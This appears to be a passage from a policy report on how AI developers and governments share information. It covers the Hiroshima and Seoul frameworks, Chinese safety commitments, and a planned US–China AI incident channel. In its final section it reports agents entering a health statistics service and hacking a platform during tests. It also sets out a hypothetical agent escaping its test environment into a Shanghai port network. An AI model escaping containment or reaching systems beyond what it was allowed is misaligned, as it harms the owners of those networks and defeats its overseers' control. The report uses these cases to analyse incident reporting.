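During Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 drew up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD opened the Hiroshima reporting framework in February 2025 so that companies could show how they apply the code. Its questions follow the code's 11 actions, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists seven subjects: risks, information security, transparency, governance, ways of marking AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. The questions concern policies and practices, so a company could answer them fully without giving any test results.

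Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that promised at the start to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first round produced 25 reports. On 4 May 2026, the *Hiroshima AI Process* page of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, still listed 25 organisations with published reports, so participation had apparently not grown.

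The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reviewed nine leading developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and found reports from only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three Chinese developers in the index, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, had not reported. The institute notes that they are not based in a G7 country, but that need not stop them, since the Indian company Infosys has promised to file a report.

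The OECD published an analysis of the first reports in September 2025. The institute considers it one of the first comparisons of how developers manage risk, but it compares companies' descriptions of themselves. The OECD does not mention audits or penalties for false answers in its announcements about the framework.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler second version, which covers agents and has separate questions for organisations that build models, build applications or only use AI. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, as well as a preparatory school, the Paris transport operator RATP and the online clothes shop Zalando. Anthropic and Google are not on the list, although both reported under the first version. The update may help small firms, but it does little for a government worried about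 a handful of frontier developers. G7 leaders showed limited interest, and Brookings observed that their June statements did not mention the process.

### The Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A framework has to explain when a risk would become intolerable, how the company will keep its models below that threshold, and what it will do if a model crosses it. A company that cannot reduce the risk must not develop or deploy the model. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents.

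Signatories also promised to report what their models can do. They may withhold details if disclosing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share these details with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they have their headquarters. The US government is therefore supposed to learn more about OpenAI than the Chinese government does, and the reverse is true for a Chinese signatory. This does little to reduce uncertainty between the two governments, but companies would have been very unlikely to sign a pledge to share their secrets with a rival state.

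Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. Before the Paris summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that more Chinese signatures could help lay the groundwork for an international consensus among AI companies. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed in February 2025. The American companies Magic and Nvidia also joined, bringing the total to 20.

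The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, reported just after the Paris summit that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to keep at least one part of the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list METR was still maintaining in late 2025, shows 12 companies with a framework and six without one. All three Chinese signatories are among the six. IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents.

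The Future of Life Institute's review gives this picture of the nine leading developers in mid-2026:

| Developer | Home country | Hiroshima report | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | United States | Published | Signed, framework published |
| Meta, xAI | United States | None | Signed, framework published |
| Mistral | France | None | Signed, no framework |
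| Z.ai | China | None | Signed, no framework |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | China | None | Not signed |

Even whether a company has published a safety framework has been disputed, because nobody is officially responsible for deciding who has complied. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded that Z.ai had published a framework and was putting it into practice. METR's list contradicted this, and the institute's 2026 edition states that no such framework exists. Outsiders have little chance of establishing whether a company follows its framework when they can disagree about whether it has published one.

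Companies that do publish frameworks can also weaken them. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so a company could abandon much of what it had reported and still keep its promise to report. A company that pledges to pause only if its rivals pause also needs to know whether they have really stopped, which none of these reports would show.

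The institute's grades reflect its reviewers' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that these reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalises open developers, whose customers choose their own safeguards and whose models outsiders can examine. Mistral has a point about the capabilities of released models, but not about how a developer treats models it hasn't released.

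### What a foreign government could learn

The American frameworks contain some useful information about conduct. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely. It is unclear who could stop a Google DeepMind release if executives wanted to go ahead. Anthropic promises third-party audits but defines its danger thresholds in words rather than numbers.

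A Chinese official could use these facts to judge how much weight to give a company's promises, though not to determine how close an unreleased model is to a threshold. The Seoul signatories agreed to monitor this, but a framework is a plan and can omit the measurements.

Companies sometimes reveal more outside the two schemes. The institute sent all nine developers a survey, which Z.ai was the only Chinese company to complete. OpenAI replied that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of a serious incident. American state laws impose some duties of this kind, but an official in Beijing who expected Washington to pass on news of an accident would want to know that OpenAI's own rules did not require the company to tell Washington.

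Anthropic and OpenAI also publish regular reports on people who misuse their models. OpenAI names groups such as Spamouflage, a propaganda network linked to China, describes their methods and says how many accounts it has closed. Beijing can learn from such a report which operations an American company has noticed, something it could not easily find out otherwise.

Other information about threats stays between companies. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would tell each other about security flaws, attacks and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 it confirmed that members had shared such information, but did not say which members or what kinds of incident. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour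 private disclosure. This may well make American developers safer, but it leaves foreign governments with less public information.

### Chinese companies' own commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a separate set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. China's AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, organised them. The text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) commits companies to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose models' abilities and limits, study frontier risks, and define "realistic" baselines for risk. Unlike the Seoul signatories, the companies do not have to publish a framework by a set date.

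CAICT followed up by asking the companies for details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used in tests. It also cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. By July a public website carried brief summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* calls them "relatively generic" and finds no detailed insight into individual companies. CAICT may know much more than it published. If so, the result resembles the Seoul rule on home governments, since a Chinese state body receives the details while foreigners see only a summary.

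The organisers revised the commitments in the same month. Signatories promised to join international exchanges and prevent risks in "frontier fields", but the new text no longer mentioned agents or robots and did not define those risks. Concordia AI reports that five companies joined the original 17, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round, so outsiders could not be sure who had signed. CnAISDA, the association that represents China in exchanges with foreign institutes, says in the preamble that such commitments are a foundation for winning international trust. A summary that does not identify a company's practices seems unlikely to win that company much trust abroad.

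In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a more specific technical report outside this scheme. The laboratory had tested 18 leading Chinese and foreign models against the red and yellow lines in its risk framework. Foreign readers can examine the results, although they cover only models that the laboratory could obtain.

Chinese companies reject the charge that they neglect safety. In The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026), industry insiders argue that the companies reduce risks in their own way and that critics should not judge them from a Western perspective. The Future of Life Institute partly accepts this, and gives its reviewers information about Chinese regulation so that they do not mistake a different system for neglect. But if a company does not disclose its safeguards, foreign governments remain uncertain about them,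 however good they are.

### Whether companies disclose more or less

The best measure of the trend is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of mostly American university researchers has published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, which cover a model's inputs (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its use after release. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and collected the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They also discussed disclosures with the companies.

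The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Changes to the index explain part of the fall. The researchers replaced many indicators, raised the standard for others, and added four companies that scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Disclosure also shows signs of a real decline. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs published how much computation and electricity it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Disclosure is not growing across the industry, though the size of any fall is uncertain.

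DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. The highest score was IBM's 95, and the lowest was 14, shared by xAI and the image company Midjourney. All three are American. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged about 40, and Meta was roughly level with DeepSeek. The American frontier developers are therefore somewhat more open than their Chinese rivals, but far less open than IBM, a company that rival governments have less reason to fear.

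Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. Keohane expected reputation to help enforce international rules, but here it seems to do little more than discourage complete silence.

Companies disclose least about training data, computing power and how people use their models, which are also what a rival would most like to know about. Google, OpenAI and four others scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size. No developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a foreign reader cannot tell how much of a high score comes from the model having memorized the answers. The index counts what a company discloses but does not verify it.

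### Reports as a baseline for later checks

The Future of Life Institute admits it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. The Seoul and Chinese commitments set no penalty for a false report. A company that lied would mainly risk embarrassment, and only if an employee or outside investigator exposed the lie.

Unverified reports could still be useful later, as North Korea's doubtful nuclear declaration was to inspectors. For AI, Wan and colleagues argue more modestly that common indicators and collected reports can support industry standards and compulsory disclosure. Four American companies have weakened their promises to pause, and reviewers could see this only because the earlier versions were public.

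A company's report can serve as a baseline only if it is specific enough to check. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that training had taken 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 3.6 million joules per kilowatt-hour, that is roughly 220 to 290 billion operations per joule. An engineer who knew which chips the company used could judge whether that was plausible, and an inspector could compare the reported electricity use with electricity bills. The Chinese signatories' promise to "rigorously test" models before release includes no comparable figures to check.

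Voluntary schemes give companies little reason to be this precise, because publishing figures makes a developer's mistakes and omissions easier to find, and a description of "robust processes" is almost impossible to contradict. A common questionnaire could reduce this problem by asking all developers for the same figures, such as the date of each dangerous-capability test, the number of attempts and whether the model crossed a threshold. It would have to go to Chinese developers too. Chinese officials can compare successive versions of American companies' frameworks, but reviews of the Seoul pledge have found no framework from a Chinese signatory that American officials could use in the same way.

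## Where China takes part and where it is absent

The Chinese government has been more willing than Chinese companies to take part in international arrangements on AI. Since 2023 it has joined most of the arrangements through which governments discuss AI or sponsor reviews of the evidence, but it does not take part in the main ones through which governments test models together or question developers.

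| Arrangement | Date | China's position | Reason for any absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit | November 2023 | Signatory | |
| Seoul summit, ministers' session | May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Declined |
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 and February 2025 | Three companies signed | Other companies did not sign |
| International Network | Since November 2024 | Absent | Left out at the start, and it is unclear who decided |
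| Paris summit | February 2025 | Signatory | |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Since February 2025 | No report from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai | State outside the G7; companies free to report |
| *International AI Safety Report* | February 2026 edition | Government nominee, but no company reviewers | Unclear |
| UN scientific panel | Since February 2026 | Two members | |
| G7 summit at Évian | June 2026 | Absent | Not a G7 member or one of the partner countries |
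| UN Global Dialogue | July 2026 | Member, like all UN states | |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Since July 2026 | Founder and host | |

The Chinese government's one clear refusal came at the Seoul summit. Its delegates attended the ministers' session, but China did not sign the closing statement, which 27 other countries and the European Union signed. The decision is hard to interpret, because China had signed the Bletchley declaration six months earlier and signed the Paris statement nine months later. It sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to Paris, although his delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*.

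China is absent from the G7 because it is not a member. France, the host in 2026, brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries and invited the heads of several AI companies. Brookings lists the sharing of information about AI incidents among the subjects, so the G7 discussed it without one of the two countries most likely to have such incidents. Membership rules do not explain why Chinese developers have not answered the Hiroshima questionnaire. Either the companies see no benefit in answering or their government has discouraged them, and no public evidence shows which.

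China's absence from the International Network is harder to explain. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes China as "left out" when the Network began in November 2024. China had no AI safety institute then, so it had no obvious body to send. That can't be the whole explanation, because Australia was a founding member and didn't announce its own institute until a year later. It is unclear whether China asked to join or whether any member proposed inviting it. Since at least February 2025, China has had a body that it presents as its counterpart to the American and British institutes.

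### The China AI Safety and Development Association

That body is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Its Chinese name literally means "network", as AI Frontiers points out, and that word describes it better than "association". Eight existing institutions founded it: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

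Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, conclude from dozens of interviews that the association's main job is to represent China abroad. It does not appear to test models itself. Some of its members do, checking for dangers ranging from text that harms China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of these tests sometimes unclear. Because the association is a network, Beijing does not have to choose one institution as its champion. The structure also lets China join conversations about frontier risks without imposing new rules on its own developers.

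A foreign official who talks to CnAISDA can't be sure how far it speaks for the state. In early 2025 Concordia AI noted that the association claimed government backing, but no government representative had publicly confirmed it. Singer and colleagues considered the claim credible but the exact relationship unclear. The people involved are well connected. They include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

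The association gives outsiders little information about AI capabilities. It has endorsed Chinese companies' safety commitments, and its public meeting notices list speakers and subjects but not test results. Foreign readers have to get those from members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's larger project is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. No Western power signed. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed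 on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

On 6 November, China became the first to ratify the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported the vote. By 9 November, the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it still needed two more at that point.

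The mandate does not oblige members to disclose what their models can do, report accidents or admit testers. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets four purposes: to develop AI for everyone's benefit, widen cooperation, narrow the gap in access, and address risks collectively. The organization's functions under Article 3 are to match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, help members build capacity, align their strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development, support the UN's work and cooperate with other international bodies. Article 3 also restricts the organization to civilian AI.

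The Council of members could try to add such duties later. It can set up subsidiary bodies, and it decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those could carry a vote. Magliveras thinks the organization could even make binding rules without a new treaty.

The World AI Cooperation Organization's sponsors have promised that membership will bring no unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development, according to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report by Sun and Zhou (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. Sun and Zhou list its priorities as capacity building, practical cooperation between suppliers and users, and support for the UN. A country that joined on those terms could fairly object to a compulsory test.

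The signed agreement omits several stronger measures that had already been proposed. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a website on international law, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with authority to monitor compliance. In China, a report by the World Internet Conference, a body close to the country's internet regulator, called for cross-border early warning backed by shared testing platforms, and for emergency procedures to suspend risky experiments, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*.

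Participants in the Brookings discussion in July called the organization more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. That criticism is fair if the aim is to inform a rival, but poorer members may want access to models, training and equipment, which the organization could well provide without making China's own AI any more transparent.

Any state, including the United States, may apply to join. Some countries already belong to groups on both sides. Kenya belongs to both the International Network and the new organization. Kazakhstan signed in Shanghai a few weeks after it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip and AI supply chains. Such countries could pass information between the two camps, although neither Kenya nor Kazakhstan has a frontier developer whose secrets would interest Washington or Beijing.

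### Beijing's reasons

The Chinese government's first argument is that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether a new bilateral dialogue with the United States marked a shift towards the American approach. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated this position and added that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes him calling the talks part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

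Beijing also argues for equal access. President Xi Jinping presented the Shanghai organization as an answer to the call of the Global South (developing countries). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the same conference that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The complaint has substance, since Fudan University cites a UN finding that 118 countries had taken part in none of the influential international processes on AI governance.

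The third argument is against closed groups. A Chinese official quoted by China Daily rejected "closed and exclusive development models" and technological monopolies. Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. The initiative, which appears in UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025), calls for an open and fair system built through dialogue. A testing network of ten members, most of them American allies, is clearly open to this objection.

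These reasons fit much of the record. China has a place in both of the UN's new AI bodies. But its government also signed declarations at Bletchley and in Paris, and it has built a new organization outside the UN. Singer and colleagues read CnAISDA as a sign that Beijing will discuss frontier risks beyond its usual venue. China therefore prefers the UN but will also work elsewhere. The preference is convenient for China too. The UN's 193 member governments can't safely share test questions on biological weapons or records of a successful hacking attempt, so a country that insists on the widest forum will rarely have to answer the most detailed questions.

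### Weaknesses and export controls

Another reason may be fear of exposure, which Coe and Vaynman see behind earlier refusals of inspection. Joint tests might reveal that Chinese safeguards fail easily, and CAICT's anonymous results are consistent with that worry. But anyone can already look for such flaws in many of the strongest Chinese models, because their developers have published the parameters. Participants in the Brookings discussion noticed a shift towards more staged releases under commercial pressure. If that continues, Chinese companies will have more to hide than they did in 2025.

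American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, give Chinese companies a stronger motive to keep secret how they train models. Suppose a Chinese developer stated that it had trained a model on 20,000 restricted chips in a data centre abroad. The figure would make its report more credible, because outsiders could use it to check the developer's other claims, but American officials could also use it to cut off that access. The controls also make cooperation harder to defend within China. According to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a briefing on the signing, Beijing portrays them as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony.

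Both explanations are inferences from China's interests, since Chinese officials have little reason to admit to either. A more ordinary explanation may account for as much. Singer and colleagues thought that Beijing's immediate priority was economic growth, and that it backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions. A government with those priorities would readily send delegates but be slow to require disclosures, even if it had nothing to hide.

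### American reluctance

Washington has security reasons for keeping Chinese testers at a distance. People who test models together learn how to draw out dangerous abilities, and that skill is useful to an attacker. CnAISDA's membership adds to the concern because it includes CCID. Singer and colleagues report that one arm of CCID works in the military industry and lists testing among its services there. They found CCID's role in CnAISDA puzzling and suggest that it may only provide coordination, but an American official could still reasonably worry about where shared material would end up.

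The argument for exclusion is weaker for the tests the Network has run so far. They used mostly open models and public puzzles, so a Chinese laboratory would have learned something about method but almost nothing about secret American models. Exclusion will protect more information if the members start testing unreleased systems, or testing whether models can help make biological weapons. But exclusion has also left Chinese and American laboratories without a joint exercise in which to find out why their scores differ.

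Politics is also an obstacle to contact. CAISI says it aims to counter authoritarian influence, which would make inviting Beijing awkward. Singer and colleagues expected contact to suffer from hawkish attitudes in both countries and from an American administration more interested in AI's opportunities than its dangers. Washington has also been reluctant to support wider international efforts. It opposed the UN panel, declined to back the 2026 Safety Report, and sent a White House adviser to the Global Dialogue to speak about growth and adoption. China was more willing to take part in these efforts, so Chinese secrecy alone can't explain the lack of contact.

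### Unofficial meetings

Scientists and former officials from the two countries still meet in what diplomats call track 2 dialogues. One took place in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, two days after the signing ceremony. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes the evening, which CnAISDA organized for more than 70 people, including members of conference delegations from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies.

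Yao opened with his team's progress on safety benchmarks and automating tests of frontier models. He named misuse, long-term loss of control and the erosion of people's thinking as the main dangers. Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is. The participants then discussed test methods, mutual recognition of standards and the role of safety institutes.

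No formal body regularly brings American and Chinese specialists together for that conversation. China is outside the Network, the United States is outside the Shanghai organization, and delegates at the UN mostly state their governments' positions. In a closed meeting, a tester can explain why a benchmark failed, or ask what a Chinese laboratory means by "high risk", without committing a government to anything. The public account includes no test results and attributes no remarks to foreign guests, so outsiders can't tell how candid the discussion was.

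Participants can pass what they learn on to governments. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, appeared at another forum during the same conference with Yoshua Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists open-weight models and AI that improves itself among the forum's subjects. Zhou also chairs a Chinese standards group whose vice-chairs include a researcher from the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, he suggested exploring international recognition of test results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Ideas that foreign scientists discuss with Zhou could therefore enter a Chinese standard, but he can't promise them that Chinese companies will show their results to anyone abroad.

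## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments moved beyond unofficial meetings and agreed to set up a line for telling each other about serious AI incidents. Unlike the UN panel or the Hiroshima questionnaire, the channel is meant to pass information between rivals, and it concerns conduct more than capabilities. The two governments have published almost nothing about how it will work.

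### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

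President Donald Trump revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed on talks between their governments on AI. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected something narrower at the time, a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful AI models from criminals and other non-state groups. Such a protocol would not require either government to admit anything about its own side.

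Fudan University noted that trade officials then took over from the diplomats and science officials who had handled the Geneva round. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, twelve days after three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent announced a standing dialogue and an American proposal for notices about AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the notices would work. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

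The trade teams had already held eight rounds of talks, so they offered the steady contact between officials that Keohane valued. But the arrangement exposes the AI talks to tariff disputes. In September the two countries extended their trade truce only to 10 January 2027, and a government that wanted to retaliate over trade could neglect the AI channel with little harm to itself. Finance officials are also an odd choice for reporting computer intrusions, unless specialists support them.

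### Two announcements of one agreement

Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would meet by November, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese version followed on 26 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with the next round in November, and a channel for "AI-related incidents".

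CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's announcement does not use the term. The American wording may simply reflect Trump's preference for it as a name for the technology in general. But researchers usually reserve the word for AI far beyond human ability, and in that sense the American text would cover almost nothing that has happened so far. "AI-related incidents", by contrast, could include a crashed delivery drone or a faked video that starts a bank run. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence again in November without going into its definition.

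ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. An error by a military AI system could therefore fall under either the AI channel or the military one, and the people running each might assume that the other would handle it. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, relays a CNN report of such an error. In spring 2026, during the conflict with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped them.

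Huxiu's commentator suspects that this story prompted the channel, because CNN published it two days before the New York talks. The timing is weak evidence, since Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) shows that the two governments were planning the talks by July. The case is more useful as a test of the wording. Washington could argue that there was no incident to report, because no model escaped and nobody boarded the ship, even though the mistake nearly caused an armed confrontation.

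### The exchange due in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. An exchange about testing could begin to explain why American and Chinese laboratories score the same model differently. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention these subjects, so they were American hopes more than an agreed agenda.

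It is unclear whether the exchange took place. A week after the speech, neither government had announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account mentions neither a round of the dialogue nor the incident channel. The governments did publicise another new body, their Board of Trade, which held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

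BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but Xinhua's account includes no such agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Officials may have met quietly in the last week of November, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the dialogue. Either way, there is no known agreement on how the channel should work.

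### What the governments have left open

Chinese officials appear to know which details the channel still lacks. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that the September round had been too rushed for details. The commentary expresses the hope that the November round would settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to comply.

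The definition of an incident is the hardest of these. Bessent spoke of threats to national security in September and of serious incidents in November. Huxiu's commentator expected a dispute over who decides whether a threat is serious, since Beijing would not accept a threshold that Washington set alone. The two sides could define incidents by damage or by behaviour. If an agent leaves its test environment and copies itself to a rented server but harms nobody, only a rule based on behaviour would cover it. Such a rule would also produce many more notices.

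Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to warn the other about its own models, but it is unclear how this applies to open-weight models. If a criminal in Brazil downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese developer may never find out. Beijing and Washington could reasonably disagree about whether China had anything to report.

Neither government has publicly named the office that will send or receive notices. Nor has either said whether the receiver must acknowledge a notice, investigate it, share what it finds or refrain from retaliating. A promise not to retaliate would raise Keohane's problem of moral hazard, but without one, a government might expect to gain little by reporting its own incident.

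### One notice, step by step

An AI agent could realistically escape from a test and enter a foreign network. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, and that its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking ability. At midnight the agent escapes the test environment and enters the network of a port operator in Shanghai. The port's engineers notice at 3 a.m. and trace the connection to American servers. The company discovers the escape at 8 a.m., spends twelve hours working out what happened, and calls Washington. Officials there need four more hours to approve a notice. It reaches Beijing 24 hours after the break-in and 21 hours after the Chinese side first saw what looked like an American attack.

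| Washington's notice | What Beijing learns | What Beijing may doubt | What Washington may want to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's agent did this by accident | Washington's version of the motive | Whether the story covers a spying operation | Any government part in the test |
| The machines it reached, with times | Where to look for damage | Whether the list is complete | What American agencies already know about the network |
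| How it got in | A flaw to repair | Whether it left another way in | The agent's skill, or a flaw that American spies also use |
| The company has stopped it | The immediate danger is over | Whether copies are still running | How long the company failed to notice |

A state that attacked deliberately could just as easily claim an accident, so by Fearon's reasoning the claim should persuade nobody. The list of machines is much better evidence, because Chinese engineers can compare it with their own records and a spy agency that handed over a complete list would lose its access. But the details that make a notice believable also reveal capabilities, which is Ding's problem of warnings that give away progress. If the notice showed that the agent took 40 minutes to reach the port's cranes through a flaw nobody had reported, Beijing would learn more about an unreleased American model than it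 could from a company's safety framework.

Beijing would also have secrets to protect, because a full reply would show Washington how quickly Chinese engineers detected the intrusion and how much damage one agent can do to a port. Its safest answer would be a bare acknowledgement, but then the American company would not learn whether its agent had left something running.

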